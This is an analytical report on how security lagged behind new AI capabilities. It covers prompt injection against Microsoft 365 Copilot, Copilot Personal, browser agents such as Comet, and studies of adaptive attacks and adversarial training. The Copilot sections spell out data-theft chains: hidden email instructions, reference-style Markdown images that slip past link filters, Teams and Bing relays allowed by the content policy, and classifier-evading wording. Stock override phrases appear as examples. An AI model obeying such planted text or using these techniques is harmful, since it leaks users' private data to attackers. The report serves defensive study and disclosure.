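# How Security Trails New AI Capabilities: Eight Cases from Deployed AI Systems

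## What security lag means and how to measure it

Security lag is the time between a new capability reaching users and an adequate protection reaching them by default. Such delays are much older than AI. For most of the web's first two decades, pages crossed the internet without encryption. Websites that kept their records in databases were open for more than ten years to a simple attack that let strangers read or delete those records. In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies began to connect large language models, the programs behind such chatbots, to search engines, email and office software. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) listed Bing Chat, Google's Bard, Microsoft 365 Copilot and many ChatGPT plugins, all within a few months, and argued that adequate guardrails and safety evaluations had not kept up. Many of the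 products that followed are AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools to do things such as send email, browse or run code.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw or blocks its use. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, which scanners and administrators use to find what needs patching. A severity score, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, measures how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage would follow, but not whether attackers are using it.

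### The four dates

Measuring a product's security lag requires four dates. The product release is the day ordinary users could first use the capability. The first public warning is the day anyone could first read that this kind of product had this kind of weakness; a private report to the company does not count. The first working attack is the earliest known date someone exploited the weakness in the product itself, rather than in a laboratory imitation. The default fix is the day users got a protection without having to choose or configure it.

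The lag runs from the release to the default fix, and the dates of the warning and the working attack show what kind of delay it was. If the warning came before the release, the company shipped a publicly known problem. If a year passed between the working attack and the default fix, either the fix was hard to build or someone was slow to ship it, and the two call for different remedies. The default fix should be defined strictly, because a company can announce a protection years before most of its users have it. Optional settings and advice to administrators don't count.

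This report records criminal use separately from the four dates, and that entry is often blank. Very often the first person to break a product is a researcher who runs the attack on a test account, reports it to the company and publishes once the company has patched the flaw. This proves that the attack was possible but not that anyone lost anything. A lack of known victims is also weak evidence that no crime took place, since it may mean only that nobody looked or that the theft left no trace.

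### Web encryption, worked through

The web is a good test of the method because its move to encrypted connections is nearly complete. Browsers and websites communicate through a protocol called HTTP. Plain HTTP has no encryption, so anyone on the path between them, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, can read or change a page in transit. HTTPS is the same protocol inside an encrypted connection, with a digital certificate that lets the browser check it has reached the right site.

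The web's release is easy to date. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) puts its introduction in August 1991 and the publication of HTTP/1.0 in 1996. The security warnings came earlier. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then online. Around the same time, Steve Bellovin described serious flaws in the protocols the web would later run on, including that a computer could not verify where a message came from. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a court convicted Morris but the weaknesses remained.

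The first working attack can't be dated precisely, because reading unencrypted traffic takes no break-in. We can still distinguish demonstrated attacks from real use. In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) from Google's Chrome team noted that software for hijacking insecure connections was readily available and that attackers had used insecure HTTP to compromise people's devices in a targeted attack.

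Engineers had the remedy early. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's main protocols, published the encryption layer in 1999 and HTTPS in 2000. For years afterwards, HTTPS was used mostly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it. Cost and difficulty limited its use elsewhere.

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues from Google, Cisco and Mozilla, combined usage data from Chrome and Firefox with scans of web servers to measure HTTPS adoption in February 2017. Half of the top websites still used HTTP by default, meaning that they did not redirect visitors to the encrypted version, and most small sites did not support HTTPS at all. But most desktop browsing already went over HTTPS, because people spend much of their time on a few large sites. In the same month, the lag was therefore more than half gone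 when measured by browsing but far from over when measured by sites.

The choice of unit also affects the measurement. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who run the same Google search and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab and loads ten pages, one of them encrypted, so 10% of the page loads are encrypted. The other uses the back button between results, which reloads Google each time and raises the share to 50%.

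The number of top sites with HTTPS by default doubled between early 2016 and early 2017, during three overlapping pushes toward encryption. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate service, had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017. Early that year, Firefox and Chrome began warning people against typing passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. *Policy to Require Secure Connections across Federal Websites and Web Services* (Scott, 2015) required US federal agencies to serve every public site only over a secure connection, and *HTTPS Everywhere for Government* (Scott, 2015) gave them until the end of 2016. Because of the overlap, we cannot tell from the timing how much each push contributed. Thompson and colleagues found that HTTPS rose from between 30% and 45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 to between 95% and 99% around 2020, and then levelled off.

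The remaining few percent still mattered, because an attacker needs only one insecure visit. In 2022 Chrome added an optional setting that warns users before any such visit, and in October 2026 Google turned it on for everyone. Announcing the change in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explained that the old "Not Secure" label was not enough because it appears only after the connection, when the user's data has already been exposed. The warning does not cover addresses on a local network, such as a home router's settings page, which cannot easily get certificates. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, according to a Google figure reported in Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026).

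The length of the lag depends on what counts as the default fix. If it means that nearly all visits were encrypted, the fix arrived around 2020, about 29 years after the web began and 20 after HTTPS was ready. If it means that the browser asks users before opening an unencrypted site, the fix arrived in October 2026, 35 years after the web began and 26 after HTTPS was ready. Only Chrome users got it then, and Google describes Chrome as the first browser to do this by default for everyone. The second, stricter definition is better for comparing products, but it makes every lag look longer and needs a note on who got the fix.

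### What AI adds to the attack surface

The attack surface of a system is every point where an outsider can feed it input or reach its data and functions. A chatbot that only answers questions has a small attack surface because only its user can feed it text. An agent that sorts a mailbox has a larger one because anyone who knows the address can send it text.

The input is therefore the first part to grow. Greshake and colleagues sorted the ways an outsider's text can enter it. The text can sit on a web page or in a social media post until a search brings it up, or come by email. For code-completion tools, it can be inside a published code library. A user can also paste it in unknowingly after copying it from the attacker's site. In their test of the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions on the open page affected the model's answers even though a person could not see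 them.

An agent's tools rely on credentials, such as passwords, login sessions or access keys, and the agent usually uses its user's own. Anyone who steers the agent can do whatever those credentials permit. A common goal is exfiltration, which means moving private data out to the attacker. An agent that can both read files and send messages already has the tools to do this.

Agents also use third-party add-ons. Many connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Anyone can write an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data through this standard. A harmful add-on can contain ordinary malicious code or text meant to mislead the model.

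An AI system is still software. The model is a set of files that someone downloads, and some file formats can run code when loaded. The servers have bugs like any other servers. Developers often run an agent inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, but sandboxes can have flaws.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides the attack surface more finely and adds long-term memory and messages between agents, which a chatbot lacks. A document that an agent reads today can leave an entry in its memory that changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated conversation, and neither conversation looks suspicious on its own. A compromised agent can also mislead other agents through the messages it sends them.

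Chu argues that agents invert the intended order of trust. An agent is supposed to give most weight to its developer, then to the company deploying it, then to the user, and least to whatever it comes across while working. In practice, tool output goes straight back into the model's input with nothing to mark it as less trustworthy. Chu reviewed 116 papers and traced every tool-layer attack they describe to this inversion, but classified the papers alone, so the result reflects one reader's judgment. The survey also offers a proof that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack at another. The proof assumes that a defence looks only at its own layer's data, so the conclusion is nearly true by definition, but it is a useful reminder that a filter on incoming email, for example, will never notice a malicious add-on.

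### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a page, email or file that the model reads, so the attacker never interacts with the system directly.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a harmless example involving a tool for recruiters. The developer writes a fixed instruction to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements. For each candidate, the program attaches the text of the CV to that instruction and sends both to the model. One candidate has added a line hidden from the recruiter, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives a single run of text containing two instructions, one from the employer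 and one from the candidate. If the candidate's instruction has more influence on the output, the candidate gets an interview without breaking into any system.

Programmers had seen a similar problem before in SQL injection. Many websites look up records with SQL, a language for querying databases, and a carelessly written site builds each query by inserting the visitor's input directly into a command. When someone logs in as "anna", the site requests the record where the username is 'anna'. An attacker can instead type a quotation mark, a semicolon and a command to delete the table. The quotation mark ends the name early, and the database runs the command that follows.

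SQL injection has a complete fix, the parameterised query. The developer sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database treats the name only as a value, so if someone enters a command as their name, the database searches for that text as a name and finds no match.

A language model has no such placeholder. It breaks its whole input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts which token is likely to come next. The employer's instruction and the candidate's CV are tokens in the same sequence. A developer can add a heading that announces the CV, or a warning to disregard any orders inside it, but these are also tokens. They make a good answer more likely, and training and filters can make it considerably more likely still, but none of these measures creates a boundary that the model cannot cross.

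A company called Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and a Twitter user raised the idea publicly that month. The name caught on in September, after Riley Goodside posted examples made with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate text from English to French, but the text included an instruction to ignore the directions above and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again after Goodside rewrote the prompt to warn that the text might contain tricks and should be translated regardless.

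The next day, the programmer Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. He hoped for a similar fix, with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate slots for instruction and input, and that text in the input slot could hijack that model too. The interface separated the two, but the model still worked on tokens. By April 2023 Willison had added that such a fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

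The first public target of prompt injection was a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup released on 15 September 2022, three days after Willison's post warning of the attack. The bot used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet mentioning remote work. Within a few days of the warning, people had got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten the president. These were pranks on a live product, more serious than a laboratory demonstration but much less serious than a crime. The day after the bot appeared, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

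In all of this, the attacker typed directly to the model. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which a stranger plants text for someone else's assistant to find. This changed who was at risk, because until then people had mostly tricked chatbots they were using themselves. They tried the attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built with GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. A short planted text could tell the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere, and the attacker could often state a goal and leave the model to work out the steps. Their worked examples show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed. Later researchers have measured that with an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack achieves its goal. The rate per attempt and the rate per scenario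 can differ widely, since an attacker who fails nine times and succeeds once has still succeeded in that scenario.

In a December 2025 article for the NCSC, David C writes that it is "very possible" developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection the way they did SQL injection. The article treats the model as a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are confusable by nature, so the practical course is to limit what a confused model can do and to leave language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

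The argument rests on how current models process text, so it doesn't rule out a different design that keeps instructions and data apart. The comparison with SQL injection makes it worrying. Researchers described that flaw in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks, even though it had a cure. Prompt injection has no such cure. A default fix for it closes one route from planted text to harm, such as a link that carries data out, or limits the damage, but the model can still be fooled. The date of such a fix therefore marks the end of the lag for that route only.

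## Microsoft 365 Copilot and data theft by email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, including Outlook, Word and Teams. Microsoft released it to large companies in November 2023, nine months after Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, is a different product with its own protections and fix dates, although news reports often call both Copilot.

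### How a stranger's email reaches the model

A language model is not trained on a company's files, so an office assistant has to look them up. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, a search program finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to answer. Copilot uses Microsoft Graph, the interface to an organisation's data, to search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. It searches with the employee's permissions, so it can find anything the employee can open.

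Searches of this kind usually match by meaning rather than by exact words. The system cuts long documents into chunks, and a program called an encoder turns each chunk into a long list of numbers. The list works like a position on a map where passages on similar subjects lie close together. The encoder places the question on the same map, and the search returns the nearest chunks. Microsoft has not published the details of Copilot's search, but the researchers who exploited it assumed a design like this.

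Copilot's search includes the employee's mailbox, and anyone can send an email there. A stranger's message can therefore end up in the model's input next to a confidential budget, as part of the same sequence of text. The attacker can't log in to Copilot, but their text reaches the model if the search retrieves their email.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, built an attack it named EchoLeak, which stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with one email and no click by the victim. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. Reddy and Gujral (2025) wrote a step-by-step case study, *EchoLeak*, using only published material and without reproducing the attack.

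The attackers first had to get their email retrieved. A short email on one subject occupies one position on the map, so only a few questions would bring it up. Aim Labs instead sent a long email with many sections, under headings such as a guide to employee onboarding, a set of HR questions and a guide to leave of absence. The same hidden instructions followed each heading, so an employee who asked Copilot about any of these subjects was likely to pull in a copy. Aim Labs had also considered garbling the text slightly, for instance by writing 5 for s. The model could still interpret the text, but the encoder would scatter the copies across the map. Aim Labs dropped the idea because it did not know which encoder Copilot used.

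Microsoft had put a classifier in front of the model that was trained to recognise and block injected instructions. It would probably have blocked an email telling Copilot to ignore its previous instructions. Aim Labs wrote its email as a request to the human recipient, without mentioning Copilot or AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia blames a shortage of good training examples, since an injection can take almost any topic, tone or language. A harder problem is that a normal email asking a colleague to gather some files can have the same wording as an attack.

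The instructions were to find the most sensitive information in the model's input, and the attacker needed a way to receive it. Copilot could not send email by itself, but a web address can carry data, because the site's server receives and records whatever follows the site's name. If Copilot wrote a link to the attacker's site with a password at the end, clicking it would send the attacker the password. Microsoft had foreseen this, so Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers.

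Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that the chat window turns into formatted text. A Markdown link usually has the address straight after the linked words, but it can instead have a label there and give the address further down, like a footnote. Microsoft's filter caught the first form and missed the second. At this point the attack worked, but the victim still had to click the link.

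Images removed the need for a click, because a browser loads them as soon as it displays a page. Markdown's syntax for images is almost the same as for links, and the same footnote form got past the same filter. The remaining obstacle was the website's Content Security Policy, which lists the domains the browser may load content from. The attacker's domain was not on the list, so the browser blocked the image.

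The list had about thirty entries, nearly all of them Microsoft services, and Aim Labs looked for one that would forward a request. A SharePoint feature did so only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service for previewing links fetched any address it received. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams server then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The attacker also wrote in the email that its reader should never refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not list it as a source.

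The employee still had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email, even though the attack was called "zero-click". The attacker could take only what was in the model's input at that moment: the conversation, the files retrieved for it, and details such as names that Copilot loads in advance. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

Microsoft began work on a fix by April 2025 and deployed one on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June, when *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), gave it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. This claim depends on Microsoft's own checks, because a victim would have seen at most a broken image.

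Early in 2024, before EchoLeak, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger got Microsoft 365 Copilot to hide mailbox data in a link, although the victim had to click it. The lag for EchoLeak's no-click route was about 18 months from the product's release, and Microsoft had a working example of the attack for the last four of those months.

### Reprompt and SearchLeak

Varonis, a data security company, reported the next two chains, which began with a link instead of an email. Many AI assistants accept a question inside a web address, so a link can open the assistant with the question already filled in. In the links Varonis studied, the text after "q=" became the prompt. An attacker could write that text, and a victim who clicked the link submitted it under their own login.

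*Reprompt* (Varonis, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal that did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers. Copilot Personal could fetch web pages, and a safeguard stripped private data from the addresses it fetched, but only on the first request. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Varonis told Copilot to make every request twice and compare the results. Copilot removed the phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent it on the second. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, such as asking for the user's location and then for a summary of the last conversation. Someone who inspected the original link would not have seen these instructions. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it about five months later, on 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026).

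Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) used the same entry point against Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches company data. The researchers were surprised that it worked there, since the business product is supposed to have stronger protections. The link contained instructions for Copilot to find an email and put its subject line inside an image address. Subject lines can be valuable because services that email login codes often put them there.

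As protection, Microsoft wrapped Copilot's finished answer in a marker that makes the browser show image code as plain text. But Copilot displays its answer as it writes, so the browser loaded the image before the marker was added. The Content Security Policy still blocked unknown domains, so Varonis sent the request through Bing, which the policy allowed. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches any image address a visitor supplies, so Bing's servers fetched the attacker's address with the email title in it.

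Microsoft's official notice of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists SearchLeak as already fully mitigated, with no known exploitation and no action needed from customers. Varonis published the details on 15 June. Neither the notice nor Varonis's account gives the date on which Varonis reported the flaw, so it is unknown how long Microsoft took to fix it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5, which The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes to the click that the attack requires. The score understates the danger, because one click on a genuine Microsoft address is not much of a barrier.

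Outside research, companies have already used links that carry prompts, though for marketing. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts were instructions for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

### One path at a time

In July 2025, a month after the EchoLeak disclosure, Microsoft (2025) described the two kinds of defence it uses. Probabilistic defences, such as the classifier, make an attack less likely to succeed. Deterministic defences, such as blocking a known route for stolen data, guarantee that a particular attack fails, and Microsoft prefers these where possible. When a researcher reports a flaw, the company wrote, it tries to "protect against the general class of issues, including variants".

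Later events do not support this. Ravia's report reproduced the full list of domains from which Copilot would load images, and Bing was on it, so anyone could see in June 2025 that Bing was a possible relay. SearchLeak used Bing a year later. In December 2026 the Aim Security researchers, now at Cato Networks, which had bought Aim, published three more no-click chains called ReLeak. One of them again sent data out in an image address that Bing fetched. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* does not name the Bing feature, so it may not be the one SearchLeak used, but Bing could still pass data to outsiders after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak.

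A wording trick close to the one used in January 2025 also got past the classifier. In the ReLeak tests, Copilot refused a direct order but obeyed the same request when the email presented it as a routine business requirement, according to the researchers' report as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack on Copilot Personal that again used a link carrying a prompt. By then, a prompt in a link only filled the text box and waited for the user to press Enter, unless the link also contained an undocumented setting that ran it immediately. Varonis learned of this setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why automatic execution was impossible. Once run, the prompt could search a Gmail account the user had connected, and in one test it extracted a password from the body of an email. Varonis reported CoSnitch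 in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the patches on 18 August 2026.

Some of the later flaws came with functions that Copilot had gained, so they provide less evidence about the quality of earlier fixes. In the second ReLeak chain, Copilot wrote the stolen data into a link inside a new Word or PDF file, and a Microsoft background service opened the link after the file was saved. In the third chain, Copilot's tool for running code sent the data out directly, although Microsoft's documentation described the tool's sandbox as cut off from the network. ChatMate, an attack method published by the security company Rubrik, also broke out of that sandbox. According to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a Japanese news item, the sandbox had no internet access but the machine underneath it did.

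| Attack | Product | What the victim did | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked Copilot a question | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | August 2025 | 13 January 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| ChatMate | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Uploaded a document | February 2026 | April 2026 |
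| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Clicked a link | Not published | By 4 June 2026 |
| ReLeak (three chains) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked Copilot a question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

The ReLeak reporting dates come from Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Nobody has reported criminal use of any of the six. Microsoft repaired individual routes and left similar ones open. The Next Web goes too far in describing Reprompt, SearchLeak and EchoLeak as each getting past protections that the previous fix was meant to establish, since Reprompt affected a different product. Leaving similar routes open was partly unavoidable, because nobody knows how to stop a model from being fooled. But the relays were avoidable, because engineers have understood for more than a decade that letting a trusted server fetch any address a stranger supplies is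 a web flaw.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post named after Ravia's report, explained the attack with a rule he calls the lethal trifecta. A system is open to this kind of theft whenever it combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out, as Copilot did. Ravia had proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for an untrusted email that makes the model use trusted data, arguing that defenders need narrow categories to build narrow defences. Willison thought the term unnecessary because the pattern was not new.

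The trifecta is useful in practice because removing any one of its three parts stops the theft, even if the model is completely fooled, though each removal has a drawback.

Without private data, Copilot would be an ordinary chatbot. A company can limit what a thief could reach by labelling sensitive files so that Copilot leaves them out of its answers, but Copilot then can't help with the documents that matter most. The labels are optional, so they don't protect companies by default.

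Removing untrusted content would mean leaving out email from outside the organisation. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should answer from internal sources by default, use outside ones only when the user asks, and never mix the two in one answer. This would have stopped EchoLeak. It would also block common office questions such as "Does the supplier's latest offer match our budget?", which needs both the supplier's email and the internal spreadsheet. The rule would still miss hostile text that a colleague had copied into an internal file. Prompts inside links need a separate remedy, which is to make the user press Enter every time. That adds one keystroke, though some people will press Enter without reading the prompt.

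For an office assistant, the least disruptive defence seems to be blocking the routes by which data can leave. Copilot could refuse to load images or show outside links whose addresses the model had written. Users would lose web pictures in answers and would sometimes have to copy an address by hand. Reddy and Gujral compared eight defences without testing them. They expected strict limits on image sources to stop the no-click leak, but did not expect measures that only label or separate outside text to do so. Finding every route is difficult. ReLeak used generated files and a code tool, and Microsoft notes that an attacker who can observe whether the assistant used a certain tool can learn one bit of information from that alone.

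A system could also impose the restriction only when it is needed. Microsoft's research project FIDES applies information-flow control, a technique that tracks where data came from and limits what a program may do with it. An assistant built this way could read a supplier's email alongside internal files, but could not then contact outside addresses for the rest of that task. A looser alternative is to ask the user. Copilot in Outlook drafts messages and lets a person send them, which works well for email. That safeguard did not help against EchoLeak, because no part of the system treated loading an image as sending data.

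### Google's layered defence in Workspace

Google described its protections for Gemini in Workspace, its competing office suite, two days after EchoLeak became public. It trains the model on examples of attacks, runs classifiers over emails and files, and surrounds outside text with reminders to the model to keep to the user's task. It also removes suspicious links from answers, asks for confirmation before risky actions such as deleting a calendar event, and notifies users when it blocks something.

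Microsoft's layers of defense are much the same. In place of Google's reminders, it uses a technique called Spotlighting, which marks outside text with delimiters, puts a special character between its words, or encodes it, and tells the model not to follow any instructions in that text. The two companies differed most over images, which Microsoft allowed from a list of trusted domains. Google said that Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, so EchoLeak's no-click route did not apply to it. Google's rule is better because it leaves attackers no trusted domains to search for one that could relay data. Its handling of links is weaker because it judges an address partly by reputation, and a new site has no bad reputation yet, although the victim would have to click the link.

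Google was describing its own product and gave no success rates for the layers working together. Its account also covered only some of its assistants. In December 2025 the security company Noma Security disclosed GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, a separate Google product that can search a company's Workspace data. A planted document, calendar invitation or email could make Gemini Enterprise put search results into the address of an outside image, which the employee's browser then loaded.

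## AI agents that browse the web

A browser agent is an AI agent that operates a web browser for its user. It reads pages as text or screenshots, and it can click, type, fill in forms and move from site to site. An attacker could reach Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing its user, and can reach a browser agent by putting text on a page it visits, including in a comment, review or advertisement. The agent often works in the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in to email, shops and banks.

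An agent that obeys text planted on a web page can bypass one of the web's older protections. Browsers stop the code on one site from reading the user's data on another, so a malicious page can't read the user's mailbox. But an agent that has read the malicious page can open the mailbox with the user's login. For Copilot, the least disruptive defence was to close the routes by which data leaves. That hardly works for a browser agent, because its job is to visit addresses and submit forms. Its safety therefore depends heavily on whether the model obeys planted text, and most research on browser agents tries to measure how often it does.

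### The first browser agents

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released a browser called Comet to its highest-paying subscribers in July 2025. In August, Anthropic first offered Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, to a small group as a research preview. OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser built around its chatbot, in October. Greshake and colleagues had publicly warned about indirect prompt injection more than two years earlier.

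In late July, about two weeks after Comet's release, the rival browser maker Brave reported a working attack to Perplexity, and it published the details in August. Brave's researchers had hidden instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, opened the user's Gmail to read the code, and posted both in a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply could then take over the account. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete.

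Within days of the Atlas release, users showed that text in a shared Google document could make the assistant reply with a phrase the writer had chosen instead of a summary. This was only a prank, but it relied on the same vulnerability to prompt injection. In December 2025 OpenAI admitted that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The UK's NCSC reached the same view that month.

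Anthropic published attack success rates for its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, in November 2025, when it opened the extension to everyone on its Max subscription plan. The attacker in its tests was a program that tried and combined known injection techniques, with 100 attempts at each test environment. Against Claude Sonnet 4 with no other protection, 13.8% of the attacks succeeded. The safeguards from the August launch reduced that only to 10.7%, and the improved safeguards to 2.0%. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the three figures were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%.

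The first users therefore had safeguards that stopped less than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If the November safeguards count as an adequate default fix, Claude for Chrome's security lag was three months. But Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate still meant a meaningful risk and that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

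Figures like these depend on how hard the attacker tries. Until late 2025, the inventors of most defences tested them against a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks designed for other purposes. In October 2025, researchers from several AI laboratories and universities tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or repeatedly adjusted to beat one particular defence. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get forbidden output.

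The researchers used four methods. Gradient descent, which needs access to the model's internals, calculates which small change to the attack text would most increase the chance of the output the attacker wants, makes that change and repeats the process. In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes attacks, is rewarded for each success, and gradually writes more of what works. The search method keeps a pool of attacks, has a language model rewrite the most promising ones, and scores the results to choose the next pool. In the fourth method, people wrote attacks by hand in a competition.

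These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although their inventors had reported success rates near zero for most of them. One defence, Meta SecAlign, trains the model to ignore instructions in outside data. It let through 2% of attacks on a standard fixed test and 96% of the search method's attacks. The search also beat three commercial or open-source detectors more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71%. One successful text told the agent that company policy required it to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. Like the EchoLeak email, it read like a routine office instruction and had no suspicious wording for a filter to catch.

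The search also got past a defence called MELON, which runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material must have prompted it, so MELON blocks the action. Without details of the defence, the search found texts that happened to work only in the first run, and it succeeded 76% of the time. When the attackers let the search use the details of MELON, it added a line telling any system summarising the text to ignore the earlier instructions. The agent then no longer took the attackers' action in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

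Attackers in the experiment could try repeatedly and see from the detectors' confidence scores how close they were to succeeding, advantages that real attackers often lack. The researchers accepted that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers, but the results show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of safety. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded every time.

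### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Companies also use automated attackers to improve their models. In adversarial training, a developer collects successful attacks and trains the model to finish the user's task despite them. A better attacker would presumably provide better training material.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested this on two small open models with two attack tools that use reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained copies of each model on each tool's attacks, using one method that rewards good outcomes and another that has the model copy correct actions. They then tested every copy on 40 tasks from another benchmark with three kinds of attack not used in its training, and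 recorded the worst of the three results.

In three of the four comparisons, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack. With outcome rewards on Qwen3-4B, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), against 11 (27.5%) for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. The other three differences were only one or two tasks and could easily be chance, and in one of them the PISmith copy did better. On the second model, Llama-8B, the two collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The study is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but weak evidence that it usually produces a worse one.

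According to the researchers, this happens because the attack tools repeat themselves. A tool might discover that it can fool the agent by claiming that the user's task is already complete. It earns the same reward for reusing that trick on the next task as for finding a new one. Both tools include a measure meant to encourage variety, but those measures are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it met the requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of rewordings of one trick may therefore teach the model to resist only that trick.

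To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and reduced these descriptions to a few basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a separate set of attacks. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its score would rise as the collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stopped rising early. The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, which gives an extra reward for working attacks that known strategies do not explain, reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same models. This supports the explanation, but a language model did the scoring. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that nobody has checked its scores against human judgment.

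Across three models, persistent adaptive attackers succeeded against agents trained with PIPETTE's attacks and training method in 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks. These tasks were a hard test because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. But the attackers were limited to a language model with 4 billion parameters and about 250 attempts per task.

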